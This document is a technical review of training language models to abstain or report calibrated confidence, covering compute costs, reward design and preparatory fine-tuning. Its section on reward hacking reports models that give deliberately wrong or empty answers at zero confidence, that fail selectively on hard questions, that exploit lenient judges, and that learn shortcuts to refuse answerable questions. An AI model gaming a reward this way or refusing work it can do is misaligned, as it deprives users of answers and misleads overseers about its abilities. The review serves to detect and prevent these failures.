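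The two parts can be added together if both are measured in units of the compute needed to generate one reply. By a common rule of thumb, training on a text takes three times as much arithmetic as reading it. The frozen reference model must also read the text, so training (*t*) takes about 4 units. Checking (*v*) takes almost no compute if a program compares strings. It takes about 9 units if a 70-billion-parameter judge checks an 8-billion-parameter model and processes about as much text as the reply contains.

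| Run | Replies generated per question | Replies trained on per question | Cost per question, string check | Cost per question, 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 10 labelling samples | 10 | 2 | 18 | 108 |
| DPO, 256 labelling samples | 256 | 2 | 264 | 2,568 |
| Semi-online DPO, 8 samples, 3 epochs | 24 | 6 | 48 | 264 |
| GRPO, 8 samples, 3 epochs | 24 | 24 | 120 | 336 |

In this table, offline training with DPO takes less compute than GRPO with 10 labelling samples, as is usually believed, but not with 256. Generation also tends to use graphics cards less efficiently than training does, because the model writes one token at a time, so the 256-sample run would probably look even worse if measured in hours. Cheng and colleagues also trained for ten epochs on half of their questions as a warm-up before DPO, which adds about 15 units per question, nearly as much as the rest of the 10-sample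 run.

The judge can use more compute than everything else. Gao and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter judge for answers of at most 64 tokens. They detected abstentions with a string search and sent only the remaining replies to the judge, so the number of judge calls falls as the model learns to abstain. Pan and colleagues used a judge the same size as the model being trained, which brings *v* down to about 1. Replacing the judge model with simple rules saves more compute but is risky. When Wei and colleagues did this, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right.

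Long prompts can reverse the ranking, because generation software can usually process a prompt once and reuse the result for every sample, while training software typically processes it again for every reply. If each question comes with 10,000 tokens of documents and each reply has 500 tokens, the 256-sample DPO run processes the equivalent of about 222,000 tokens per question and the GRPO run about 1,050,000, not counting the checks. With documents this long, the number of replies used in training affects the total more than the number of samples.

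In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the answers were all correct or all wrong for about half of the questions in each batch, and training skipped those questions. Answer-or-abstain pairs waste fewer questions, because the developer can pair an abstention with a wrong answer when every attempt fails and with a correct answer when every attempt succeeds. GRPO gets a training signal from these questions only if at least one rollout abstains.

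### Reuse, tuning and hardware

Few developers train only once. Wei and colleagues searched over three batch sizes, six learning rates and three numbers of epochs, or 54 possible combinations. A developer can reuse fixed labels in every run, but each online run has to generate and check new replies. With string checking, 256-sample labels take 256 units per question once. Each DPO run then takes 8 more, compared with 120 for each GRPO run, so DPO takes fewer units in total from the third run. With the 70B judge, it takes fewer from the eighth. With ten-sample labels, DPO takes fewer from the first run.

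Storing the answers and the number of correct ones along with the labels lets the developer change the threshold or discard doubtful questions without sampling again. But the counts apply only to the model, prompt and sampling settings that produced them. The results with borrowed labels suggest that the developer has to start over when moving to a new base model.

Pan and colleagues report the total compute used for a small online run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 656 CRAG questions for 20 updates, with 64 questions per update and 8 rollouts per question, for a total of 10,240 rollouts over roughly two passes through the questions. The run took 6.7 hours on 16 A100 graphics cards (107 card-hours), or about 38 card-seconds per rollout, including checking and training. Labelling the same questions would take 168,000 rollouts with 256 samples per question, or 6,560 with ten.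 Because of the compute required, they trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

Online training also needs more hardware at once. The generating model, the model in training, the reference model and the judge must all be available together or take turns in memory. Cheng and colleagues used 8 A100 cards for DPO, 4 to train their reward model and 32 for PPO. An offline developer can run the stages one after another and spread the labelling over idle machines. Semi-online training keeps part of this advantage, because the weights stay fixed during each interval and the generating cards can work through all its questions in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to help most with large models, where generation takes a lot of compute. DPO also saves memory during training, because each step handles two replies per question instead of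 a whole group.

For a team with a modest budget, semi-online DPO with about ten samples per question is a sensible place to start. It costs little more than the cheapest offline run and keeps the answers and labels recent. Fixed labels make more sense when the team plans many runs from one starting model and few labels change in the relabelling check.

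## Guarding against reward hacking and refusal shortcuts

Online training reinforces any behavior that earns reward, including behavior the developer never wanted. With fixed preference pairs, the model can't discover such behavior by trying new responses, but it can still fit the pairs through a shortcut, such as refusing every question of a certain type. The two methods therefore need different safeguards.

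### How a deliberate error can pay

Tan and colleagues coined the term "confidence reward hacking" for the deliberate low-confidence errors mentioned earlier. The term includes abstentions if the verifier marks them as wrong.

With *f*(*c*) and *g*(*c*) again as the rewards for a right and a wrong answer, an answer with chance *p* of being right has the expected reward

$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

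Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a safe reward:

1. Higher confidence earns more on a right answer and less on a wrong one, so *f* rises with *c* and *g* falls.
2. Honesty pays best, so for every *p* the expected reward is highest at *c* = *p* and nowhere else.
3. A better chance of being right pays more, so the best honest payoff, *E*(*p*, *p*), rises with *p*.

The paper proves that any reward meeting the second condition also meets the first. The third condition needs a separate check because a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee it.

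When the model's best answer has a probability *p* = 0.3 of being right, giving that answer and honestly stating 0.3 confidence has an expected reward of *p*², or 0.09, under RLCR. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty to push harder for calibration, the same response gets 0.02 if the answer is right and −0.18 if it is wrong, for an average of −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence gets exactly 0 under both rewards, so doubling the penalty makes it more rewarding than the honest attempt.

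| Reward | If right | If wrong | Best honest payoff at 30% | A deliberate error pays more below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | 0.09 | never |
| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² | −2*c*² | −0.12 | 50% |
| Correctness plus logarithm | 1 + log *c* | log(1 − *c*) | −0.31 | 65% |
| Brier penalty alone | −(1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | −0.21 | 100% |

A developer can test the third condition before training. At a fixed confidence, the expected reward is *g*(*c*) + *p*(*f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*)), where *p* is the chance of a right answer. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence, raising *p* never lowers the expected reward. Since *f* rises and *g* falls with confidence, the developer only needs to compare them at the lowest confidence the model can state. At zero confidence, RLCR gives 0 for both right and wrong answers, so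 it passes. The doubled penalty gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it fails.

### Why calibration scores miss it

Damani and colleagues produced a model that was perfectly calibrated but always wrong. They started with a model that answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and trained it on the Brier penalty alone, applied to the whole reply. Accuracy fell to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00. Among the confidence measures, only AUROC exposed the failure, because they could not compute it without any correct answers to rank.

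A small experiment tested the logarithmic reward. The model sees up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and unknown odds, then guesses the next draw. It can instead answer −1, which is never right, with zero confidence. When trained with RLCR, the model guessed correctly 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. When trained with a reward for correctness plus the logarithmic term, it answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy was zero with an ECE of 0.00.

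A model can also hack the reward by giving bad answers only some of the time. Tan and colleagues describe a model that could answer a question correctly, say, 60% of the time, but gets a higher reward for accurately stating 20% confidence than for accurately stating 60%. The model can give its best answer a third of the time, write gibberish otherwise, and state 20% confidence, which exactly matches its accuracy. They warn that a developer may overlook this when it affects only some questions, because overall accuracy can still rise during training.

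### Total and selective failure

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with 13 rewards. They used Qwen 2.5 3B on all four of their datasets, Qwen3 4B on two and Gemma 4 E2B on one. Two of the datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, contain mathematics problems. The other two are HotpotQA and HotpotQA-Modified, which withholds paragraphs much as Damani and colleagues did. In HotpotQA-Modified, "easy" questions keep both paragraphs needed for the answer, "medium" ones keep one and "hard" ones keep neither.

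Each Qwen 2.5 run had 500 updates, with 64 questions per update and eight rollouts per question. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent, based on 16 test replies per question. The last column multiplies the logarithm by about 0.19.

| Questions | Correctness only | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty | Correctness plus logarithm | Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
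| BigMath, medium | 75.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 31.4 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 | 62.7 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 | 42.0 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 20.9 |
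| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 65.4 |

On DeepMath, both unsafe rewards, the doubled Brier penalty and the full-strength logarithm, drove accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On HotpotQA-Modified, they reduced accuracy more on hard questions than on easy ones. Compared with training for correctness, the doubled Brier penalty led to 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones. With the full-strength logarithm, the reductions were 68% and 90%. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0. These replies are poor evidence of honesty, because the same model solved about half of the easy DeepMath problems when trained for correctness.

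Reward hacking was mostly absent on BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA, and the break-even points may explain why. With training for correctness, accuracy averages about 68% on BigMath and 66% on HotpotQA, just above the 65% at which honest answers start to earn more than giving up under the logarithmic reward. It averages about 45% on DeepMath and 42% on HotpotQA-Modified, below the break-even points of both unsafe rewards. If a model can't yet tell its good answers from its bad ones, its average accuracy determines whether giving up earns more reward. Four datasets are too few to establish this explanation, and Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions for hacking to later work.

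Damani and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the full-strength logarithm on a similar modified HotpotQA. They suggest that hacking depends on the data and model size. However, the 59.5% accuracy they report comes from test questions with both needed paragraphs supplied, so a model that gave up only on questions with missing paragraphs could have scored the same.

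### The rewards that held up, and what clipping adds

RLCR and the other rewards that meet the third condition mostly kept accuracy close to that of correctness training. The clearest exception is the Brier-log hybrid, whose accuracy on DeepMath was 33.1% on easy questions, 22.6% on medium ones and 29.2% on hard ones, between 13 and 20 points below correctness training.

The hybrid passes the test, so a deliberate error is never the best policy under it. But the proof concerns only the best possible policy, which training may not find. One possible cause is that a right answer stated with very low confidence receives hardly more reward than a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.05, the difference is 0.05 under the hybrid and 0.10 under RLCR. The hybrid also penalizes confident errors heavily, which could push a model that often makes mistakes toward confidence levels so low that being right adds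 almost no reward.

A developer who sees this happen could halve RLCR's Brier penalty. A correct answer given with zero confidence would then earn 0.5, and a wrong one would earn 0. The reward would still favor honest confidence, though half as strongly. Tan and colleagues proved that this version is safe but did not test it.

The last column of the table shows that a logarithmic reward can also work. Tan and colleagues had the model state a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted it to a confidence between 1/202 and 201/202. At 1/202, the reduced logarithm gives exactly 0 for a right answer and slightly less than 0 for a wrong one, so the reward passes the test over the whole permitted range. They suggest clipping to get this protection when a model can state more extreme values.

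Clipping alone is not enough. The full-strength logarithm failed badly with the same limits on confidence, because a right answer at a confidence of 1/202 earns −4.3 and a wrong one earns about 0. A right answer would always earn at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence only if the floor were raised to 27%, and the model could then no longer report serious doubt. The floor and the weight of the logarithm therefore have to match. The clipped reward that Wu and colleagues derived from abstention thresholds meets this requirement by adding a bonus for right answers, so that right and wrong answers earn the same reward at the floor.

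The smaller weight still leaves a meaningful incentive for calibration. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the average reward by 0.029 under the reduced logarithm and by 0.04 under RLCR.

Sometimes a developer wants the model to give up on hopeless questions. Tan and colleagues show how to build this into a safe reward by choosing a confidence *q*, then subtracting *f*(*q*) from every reward for a right answer and *g*(*q*) from every reward for a wrong one. However, the threshold below which the model earns more by giving up differs from *q*. With this change to RLCR, an honest attempt earns at most (*p* − *q*)² on average, where *p* is the model's chance of being right, while a deliberate error at zero confidence earns *q*². The honest attempt therefore earns more only when *p* is above 2*q*. If *q* is 0.25, the model earns more by giving up on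 every question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. A separate reward for abstentions is easier to set correctly.

### From overconfident to underconfident

Rewards that make honesty optimal still differ in how much they penalize overstated and understated confidence. With such a reward, the expected reward changes with stated confidence *c* at a rate of (*p* − *c*) × *s*(*c*), where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct and *s* measures how steeply the reward penalizes a misstatement near *c*. Under RLCR, *s* is 2 everywhere, so overstating and understating confidence by the same amount lower the expected reward equally. If *s* falls as confidence rises, overstating lowers it less than understating does, and if *s* rises, overstating lowers it more.

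Tan and colleagues use this to place rewards on a scale. They define two mirror-image families, Overconfidence-*k*, with *s* proportional to 1/(1 + *kc*), and Underconfidence-*k*, with *s* proportional to 1/(1 + *k*(1 − *c*)). As *k* shrinks toward zero, both families approach RLCR. As *k* grows, the first approaches the plain correctness reward and the second approaches the hybrid. The table follows their order and gives the average loss for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

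| Reward, from the overconfident end | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The correctness reward ignores confidence, so it has no built-in bias toward high or low confidence. It is the limiting case of the first family of rewards, and in practice it produced the most overconfident models.

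Tan and colleagues subtracted average confidence from accuracy and found that the trained models broadly followed this order, except for Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, which often broke the required format. The order is relative, so a reward near the underconfident end doesn't always produce an underconfident model. On BigMath, the models trained with RLCR and with the hybrid were both well calibrated.

A developer whose RLCR model remains too confident could move toward the hybrid. Underconfidence-4 is a more cautious step than adopting the hybrid. On DeepMath, its accuracy was between three and four points lower than with correctness training.

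### When the verifier is wrong

A reward can pass every test above and still teach the wrong behavior if the verifier grades answers incorrectly. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with simple rules, the trained model abstained on almost every CRAG question. The share of wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 3.6%, but the truthfulness score also fell, from 37.2 to −3.6, because the model gave almost no right answers.

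They attribute the difference to the judge's ability to recognize partly correct answers and subtle errors. A strict matcher can teach a model to abstain even when it knows the answer. Suppose the reference answer is "Luigi Pirandello" and the model's four responses are "Luigi Pirandello", "Pirandello", "It was Luigi Pirandello" and "I don't know". An exact matcher accepts only the first, so the rewards are +1, −1, −1 and 0. The abstention gets an advantage of +0.30, just as it did when two of the answers were really wrong, and the update makes the model more likely to abstain.

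If the matcher rejects a share *m* of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, an answer with chance *p* earns +1 with probability *p*(1 − *m*). Answering then beats abstaining only when

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-m)}$$

With a perfect verifier, a model gains by answering rather than abstaining when its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold rises to 63% if the verifier rejects a fifth of correct answers, and to 83% if it rejects two-fifths. If it rejects half of them, even a model that is always right gains nothing by answering.

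The model does not have to collapse into abstention, because the update also reinforces whatever wording the matcher accepts, and the model may learn that wording before it learns to abstain. Damani and colleagues checked HotpotQA answers by exact match and kept accuracy at 62%. Their model wrote its answer in a marked field, and RLCR gave it no reward for abstaining.

With a confidence reward, verifier errors distort the model's stated confidence. If the verifier rejects 30% of right answers, an RLCR model that is always right maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.7. If the developer measures calibration with the same verifier, the ECE will be zero even though the model is underconfident. A verifier that accepts some wrong answers makes the model overconfident, which is more dangerous for users. The test set therefore needs a verifier that was not used in training, or human grading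 of a sample. When Wei and colleagues regraded their trained model with three judges, its truthfulness score stayed between 35.6 and 39.7, so the model had probably not just learned what one judge accepts.

Choosing which questions to use can remove many errors before training. Damani and colleagues found that verifier noise could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues dropped multiple-choice and yes-or-no problems from DeepMath because the reference answer's format often didn't match the question, and because a bare "yes" is no evidence that the model understood the mathematics.

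When a reply has no readable confidence, Tan and colleagues assign it the worst possible value, which is the top of the scale if the answer is wrong and the bottom if it is right. A model then can't avoid the penalty for a confident error by garbling the number.

### Shortcuts in fixed pairs

DPO on fixed pairs has no live reward to exploit. If a grading program wrongly accepts an answer, the model can't earn more reward by producing similar answers. But the labelling error stays in the data and contributes to the loss on every pass.

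A model can also fit the preference pairs without learning to tell which questions it can answer. Suppose 80% of the questions about dates are labeled "unknown", so that a model matches 80% of those labels by refusing every date question. Unless the model's estimate of whether it can answer predicts the labels better than this rule, training will favor the rule, and the model will refuse date questions it could answer correctly.

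A fixed refusal sentence offers another shortcut. Cheng and colleagues used one, so training could mostly change the probability of its first few words. A model trained this way might refuse at the right times on short trivia questions but still state a doubtful date without warning in a longer reply.

There is little direct evidence of such shortcuts. The most striking case comes from supervised fine-tuning on fixed labels, not from DPO. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with reference answers for known questions and "I don't know" for unknown ones, and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems.

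| Training on CRAG | Right on GSM8K | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Reference answers only | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Reference answers and "I don't know" | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| The model's own reasoning, ending in an answer or "I don't know" | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |

The third model declined 91.3% of the problems, although the untrained model had solved 83.0% of them. This may be partly a refusal shortcut, but the model may also have declined partly because it could no longer solve the problems. Training on short reference answers alone, with no refusals, removed most of the model's mathematical ability (second row), probably because it stopped working through the problems.

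The last row supports this reading. That model learned from the same known and unknown labels, but its training replies included reasoning, and it hardly abstained. So the style of the training replies can matter as much as the labels. For DPO, a developer can sample both answers and refusals with the model's usual reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to associate short replies with refusals.

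Developers can remove much of the incentive for a shortcut by keeping the share of known questions roughly equal across question types, such as dates, names and places. They can then test whether a shortcut remains with a simple classifier given only the words of the question. If it predicts which questions are known almost as well as the trained model's abstentions do, the model may have learned little more than question types. Varying the refusal sentence also helps, as long as the grading program recognizes every version.

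Online training can also teach a model to abstain based on question type. For example, a model that is usually wrong about dates may learn to abstain on date questions in general. But as long as it still attempts the date questions it knows the answers to, the ternary reward discourages abstaining on them.

### A live judge can amplify its own bias

A fixed dataset limits the damage from a biased judge. Suppose a judge accepts any reply that names the right person, even in a list such as "Thomas Mann or Luigi Pirandello", and the untrained model writes such lists 1% of the time. In an offline run, the error affects only the small share of samples that contain lists. In an online run, lists earn +1 more often than single names do, so the model writes more of them and the error can affect a growing share of samples.

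In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found a pattern that might reflect this process. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with DPO on its own replies to general instructions. A separate reward model, trained on preferences in English, scored the replies. In the offline version, it scored 64 replies per prompt once, before training, while in the online version it scored 16 new replies per prompt as EuroLLM-9B changed. On a set of Danish language tests, the offline model was about 0.6 points better than the original by step 200 and stayed there. The online model remained within 0.2 points of the original, and its results varied much more.

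Zhang and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop in which the model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores too highly. They did not test that explanation separately, for example by checking whether the reward model's scores rose while the quality of the replies did not. The online run also had only a quarter as many replies to choose from, which could account for a gap this small. Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive because it covers one online method and one language.

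Their task also differs greatly from training a model to admit uncertainty. It involves no abstentions or stated confidence, and the reward model judges general quality without a reference answer. A verifier that compares a short answer with a known one gives a model much less to exploit. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that online DPO did far better than offline DPO on open-ended requests. The Danish result is therefore a reason to check the reward model during training, but a weak reason to prefer fixed pairs.

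### Warning signs during training

Average reward and ECE can both improve while a model learns to abstain on questions it could answer, so they are unreliable for detecting this problem. Developers need to log correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for each difficulty level and question type.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls while ECE improves and more replies state almost zero confidence | Confidence reward hacking | Whether a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence |
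| Accuracy falls mainly on hard questions | Selective hacking | The same questions in a short run with a correctness reward |
| Abstentions rise and right answers almost disappear | A verifier that is too strict | A hand-read sample of rejected answers |
| Training reward rises but a second judge's scores do not | Exploitation of the judge | Replies on which the two judges disagree |
| More replies have a missing or unreadable confidence | A gap in the format rules | The reward that such replies receive |
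| Abstentions cluster in one type of question, including easy ones | A refusal shortcut | The share of "unknown" labels for that type |

When abstentions or near-zero confidences increase, the developer can retest the model on a few hundred of the affected questions, with a prompt telling it to always make its best attempt. If accuracy returns to its earlier level, the model can still answer the questions, and the reward, the verifier or the labels need fixing. If accuracy stays low, training may have damaged the model's ability to answer, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint is safer.

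## Preparing a model for confidence training

Even when honest confidence reports earn the highest expected reward, online training may barely change the confidence a model states, because it reinforces only replies that the model samples. If the model almost never writes a low number, training has few such replies to reinforce.

### Concentrated starting confidence

Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of mathematics problems. All three models mostly used the same few high confidence values, whether their answers were right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of replies included a confidence below 0.5.

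After reinforcement learning with RLCR, Qwen3-8B still gave one of three confidence values in 68% of its replies on mathematics benchmarks. It correctly answered 91% of the problems in MATH-500 and 52% of those in MinervaMath, a harder set, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower on MinervaMath.

A short derivation shows why. Suppose the model picks its confidence from a list of values, and picks value *i* with probability $\pi_i$. It computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, $\eta_i$. Let $u_i$ be the average confidence reward for stating value *i*, and let $J = \sum_i \pi_i u_i$ be the average over all values. Raising one logit moves probability to that value from all the others, so the average reward changes at the rate

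$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If the model rarely states a value, $\pi_i$ is small, so the gradient on that value's logit is small however high its reward. The gradient is also small for a value that the model states with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, because *J* is then almost equal to that value's own reward. If Δ is the gap between the best and worst rewards, the dominant value's gradient has magnitude at most (1 − ε)εΔ, and the magnitudes for all the other values add up to at most εΔ, so the total is at most (2 − ε)εΔ. For a model that gives one value 95% of the time, this bound is 0.0975Δ. A model that split its replies evenly between the best and worst values would have a total of 0.5Δ, about five times as much.

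In the Nobel example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.3. Stating 0.9 instead of 0.3 raises the expected Brier penalty by Δ = 0.36.

| Chance of stating 0.3 | Push toward 0.3 | Groups of eight with at least one 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.090 | 99.6% |
| 5% | 0.017 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.0036 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.00036 | 0.8% |

When all eight rollouts have a stated confidence of 0.9, the right answers still receive a higher reward than the wrong ones. The update then makes the right answers more likely, but it provides no evidence about whether a lower confidence would have been better, because none of the rollouts had one.

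The same arithmetic applies to abstention. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that when a model chooses between two kinds of reply, the expected update from a group is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the probability of one kind. A model that abstains 1% of the time therefore learns about abstention roughly 25 times more slowly than one that abstains half the time.

The bound means that a model learns to use a rare value slowly, but learning speeds up once the value starts to gain probability. Wang and colleagues argue that a normal training run doesn't reach this speedup, because the model's replies tend to become less varied as training goes on. Yet in their own results, RLCR without any preparation cut Qwen3-8B's average ECE on mathematics from 0.34 to 0.14 and raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82.

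### CalibSFT

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, which they call CalibSFT. They first sample 50 replies to each of 36,915 training questions and grade them. Each reply then gets a confidence target

$$c_i^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z_i$$

where *q* is the question's success rate and $z_i$ is 1 if that reply is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If 15 of the 50 replies to the Nobel question name Pirandello, *q* is 0.30. Each right reply gets the target 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65, and each wrong one gets 0.15. The average target is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30, the same as the success rate. Using *q* alone would give every reply a target of 0.30, so the model would not learn to tell "Pirandello" from "Thomas Mann". Using correctness alone would give only zeros and ones. Weighting the two equally puts the target above 0.5 for every right answer to any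 question and below 0.5 for every wrong one.

Wang and colleagues compared five weights in a smaller experiment. The equal mix reached an AUROC of 0.80 on mathematics, against 0.73 for success rates alone and 0.68 for correctness alone. However, the mix gives a right answer to a hard question a modest target even when its reasoning is conclusive. On the Nobel question, for example, no reply can get a target above 0.65.

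The model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time, so 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. To balance them, Wang and colleagues draw 349 replies for each of the 100 possible targets and replace the confidence in each reply with its target. With balancing, the fine-tuned model put 14% of its confidences at the extremes, compared with 76% without balancing. Balancing also lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.80. Wang and colleagues accept that loss because balancing gives reinforcement learning more confidence values to explore, but they compared the balanced and unbalanced models only before that stage.

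The training data must include wrong replies so that the model learns to give low confidence scores. But imitating those replies in full would also teach it wrong reasoning. CalibSFT therefore trains on the confidence tokens of every reply, but on the reasoning and answer tokens of correct replies only. It averages the loss separately over these two groups of tokens and weights them equally, so that the long reasoning doesn't outweigh the few confidence tokens.

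| What the model imitates | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 43.6% | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Everything, without separate averaging | 58.5% | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Everything, with separate averaging | 58.5% | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Right replies only | 59.9% | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 |

### Results across five training methods

Wang and colleagues ran five reinforcement learning methods on Qwen3-8B, with and without CalibSFT first. The methods were RLCR, Rewarding Doubt, DCPO, CoCA and C3RL. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced DCPO, which gives the answer and the confidence separate rewards. CoCA and C3RL also train correctness and confidence together. The training data covered mathematics, and the tests used eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks of general reasoning and factual questions. Each cell gives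 the result without CalibSFT and then with it.

| Method | Math accuracy (%) | Math ECE | Math AUROC | General accuracy (%) | General ECE | General AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3 → 67.2 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 44.0 → 45.7 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6 → 67.6 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 43.7 → 45.6 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 63.6 → 65.1 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 43.7 → 45.6 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
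| DCPO | 64.7 → 64.8 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 44.0 → 44.8 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 65.6 → 66.2 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 43.4 → 44.6 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Every average improved. The calibration gains held up in repeat runs of RLCR and DCPO with three random seeds. For Gemma4-E2B, average ECE on six benchmarks also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12.

With CalibSFT, ECE fell in 61 of the 80 pairs of method and benchmark. One exception was DCPO on DROP, a reading test that the models find easy, where ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.14. Without CalibSFT, the model had stated roughly its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which keeps ECE low but does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. CalibSFT raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76.

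The prepared models also had more training, which could explain part of the gain in accuracy. Collecting 50 replies per question took about 147 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for a 200-step RLCR run. Collecting ten per question would take about 32. Giving the unprepared model a longer RLCR run, so that both models use the same total GPU-hours, would show how much of the improvement comes from the wider range of confidences.

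### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

While preparation changes the model's starting point, DCPO changes the training updates, because Ma and colleagues think that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model.

Suppose the model has two possible replies to a question. One is right, carries a confidence of 0.9 and has probability 0.3. The other is wrong, carries 0.8 and has probability 0.7. Average confidence is 0.83 and accuracy is 30%. An update for accuracy makes the right reply more likely, which raises average confidence further. An update that only lowers average confidence makes the right reply less likely, because it has the higher number. Ma and colleagues prove the general case by showing that the inner product of the two update directions, under a standard way of measuring them, is

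$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

Here ℓ is the calibration loss and *c* is the average confidence, so the derivative is positive when the model is overconfident. *R* is 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, and φ is the confidence in the reply. If right replies tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the updates conflict.

The proof covers less than it seems to because it holds the accuracy target fixed, although raising accuracy also narrows the gap. It also concerns average confidence, while RLCR penalizes each reply separately. In the example, RLCR's penalty is 0.01 for the right reply and 0.64 for the wrong one, so its calibration term also favors the right reply.

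Interference can still arise in another way, when correct rollouts differ in stated confidence. Suppose four rollouts are all correct, with a stated confidence of 0.9 in three and 0.2 in the fourth. RLCR gives the first three a reward of 0.99 each and the fourth 0.36, which is 0.47 below the group's mean. Because the update covers the whole reply, the fourth rollout's low stated confidence also makes its correct reasoning less likely.

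DCPO prevents this by computing two advantages for each rollout. The reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based only on correctness, which is zero for all four rollouts here. The confidence tokens get their own, based on the reward

$$R_c = -\,\big|\,c - (0.5\,\tilde{R} + 0.5\,z)\,\big|$$

where $\tilde{R}$ is the share of the current group that is right. The target has the same form as CalibSFT's, but DCPO recomputes it from eight new rollouts each time instead of using 50 old ones.

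Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode turned off, and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO matched the correctness-trained model, which scored 60.4% when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence. DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy, as their ECEs are close. The pattern was similar on three programming benchmarks, where DCPO had an accuracy of 51.5% and an ECE of 0.175, compared with 48.2% and 0.186 for RLCR.

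Wang and colleagues' runs don't show the same loss of accuracy. With the same base model, RLCR reached 65.3% on mathematics without preparation, DCPO 64.7% and a correctness reward 64.2%. Wang and colleagues allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens, while Ma and colleagues stopped at 3,000, and the training setups differed in other ways. How much a combined reward lowers accuracy therefore seems to depend on the setup, so it makes sense to compare RLCR with a short correctness-only run before adding separate rewards.

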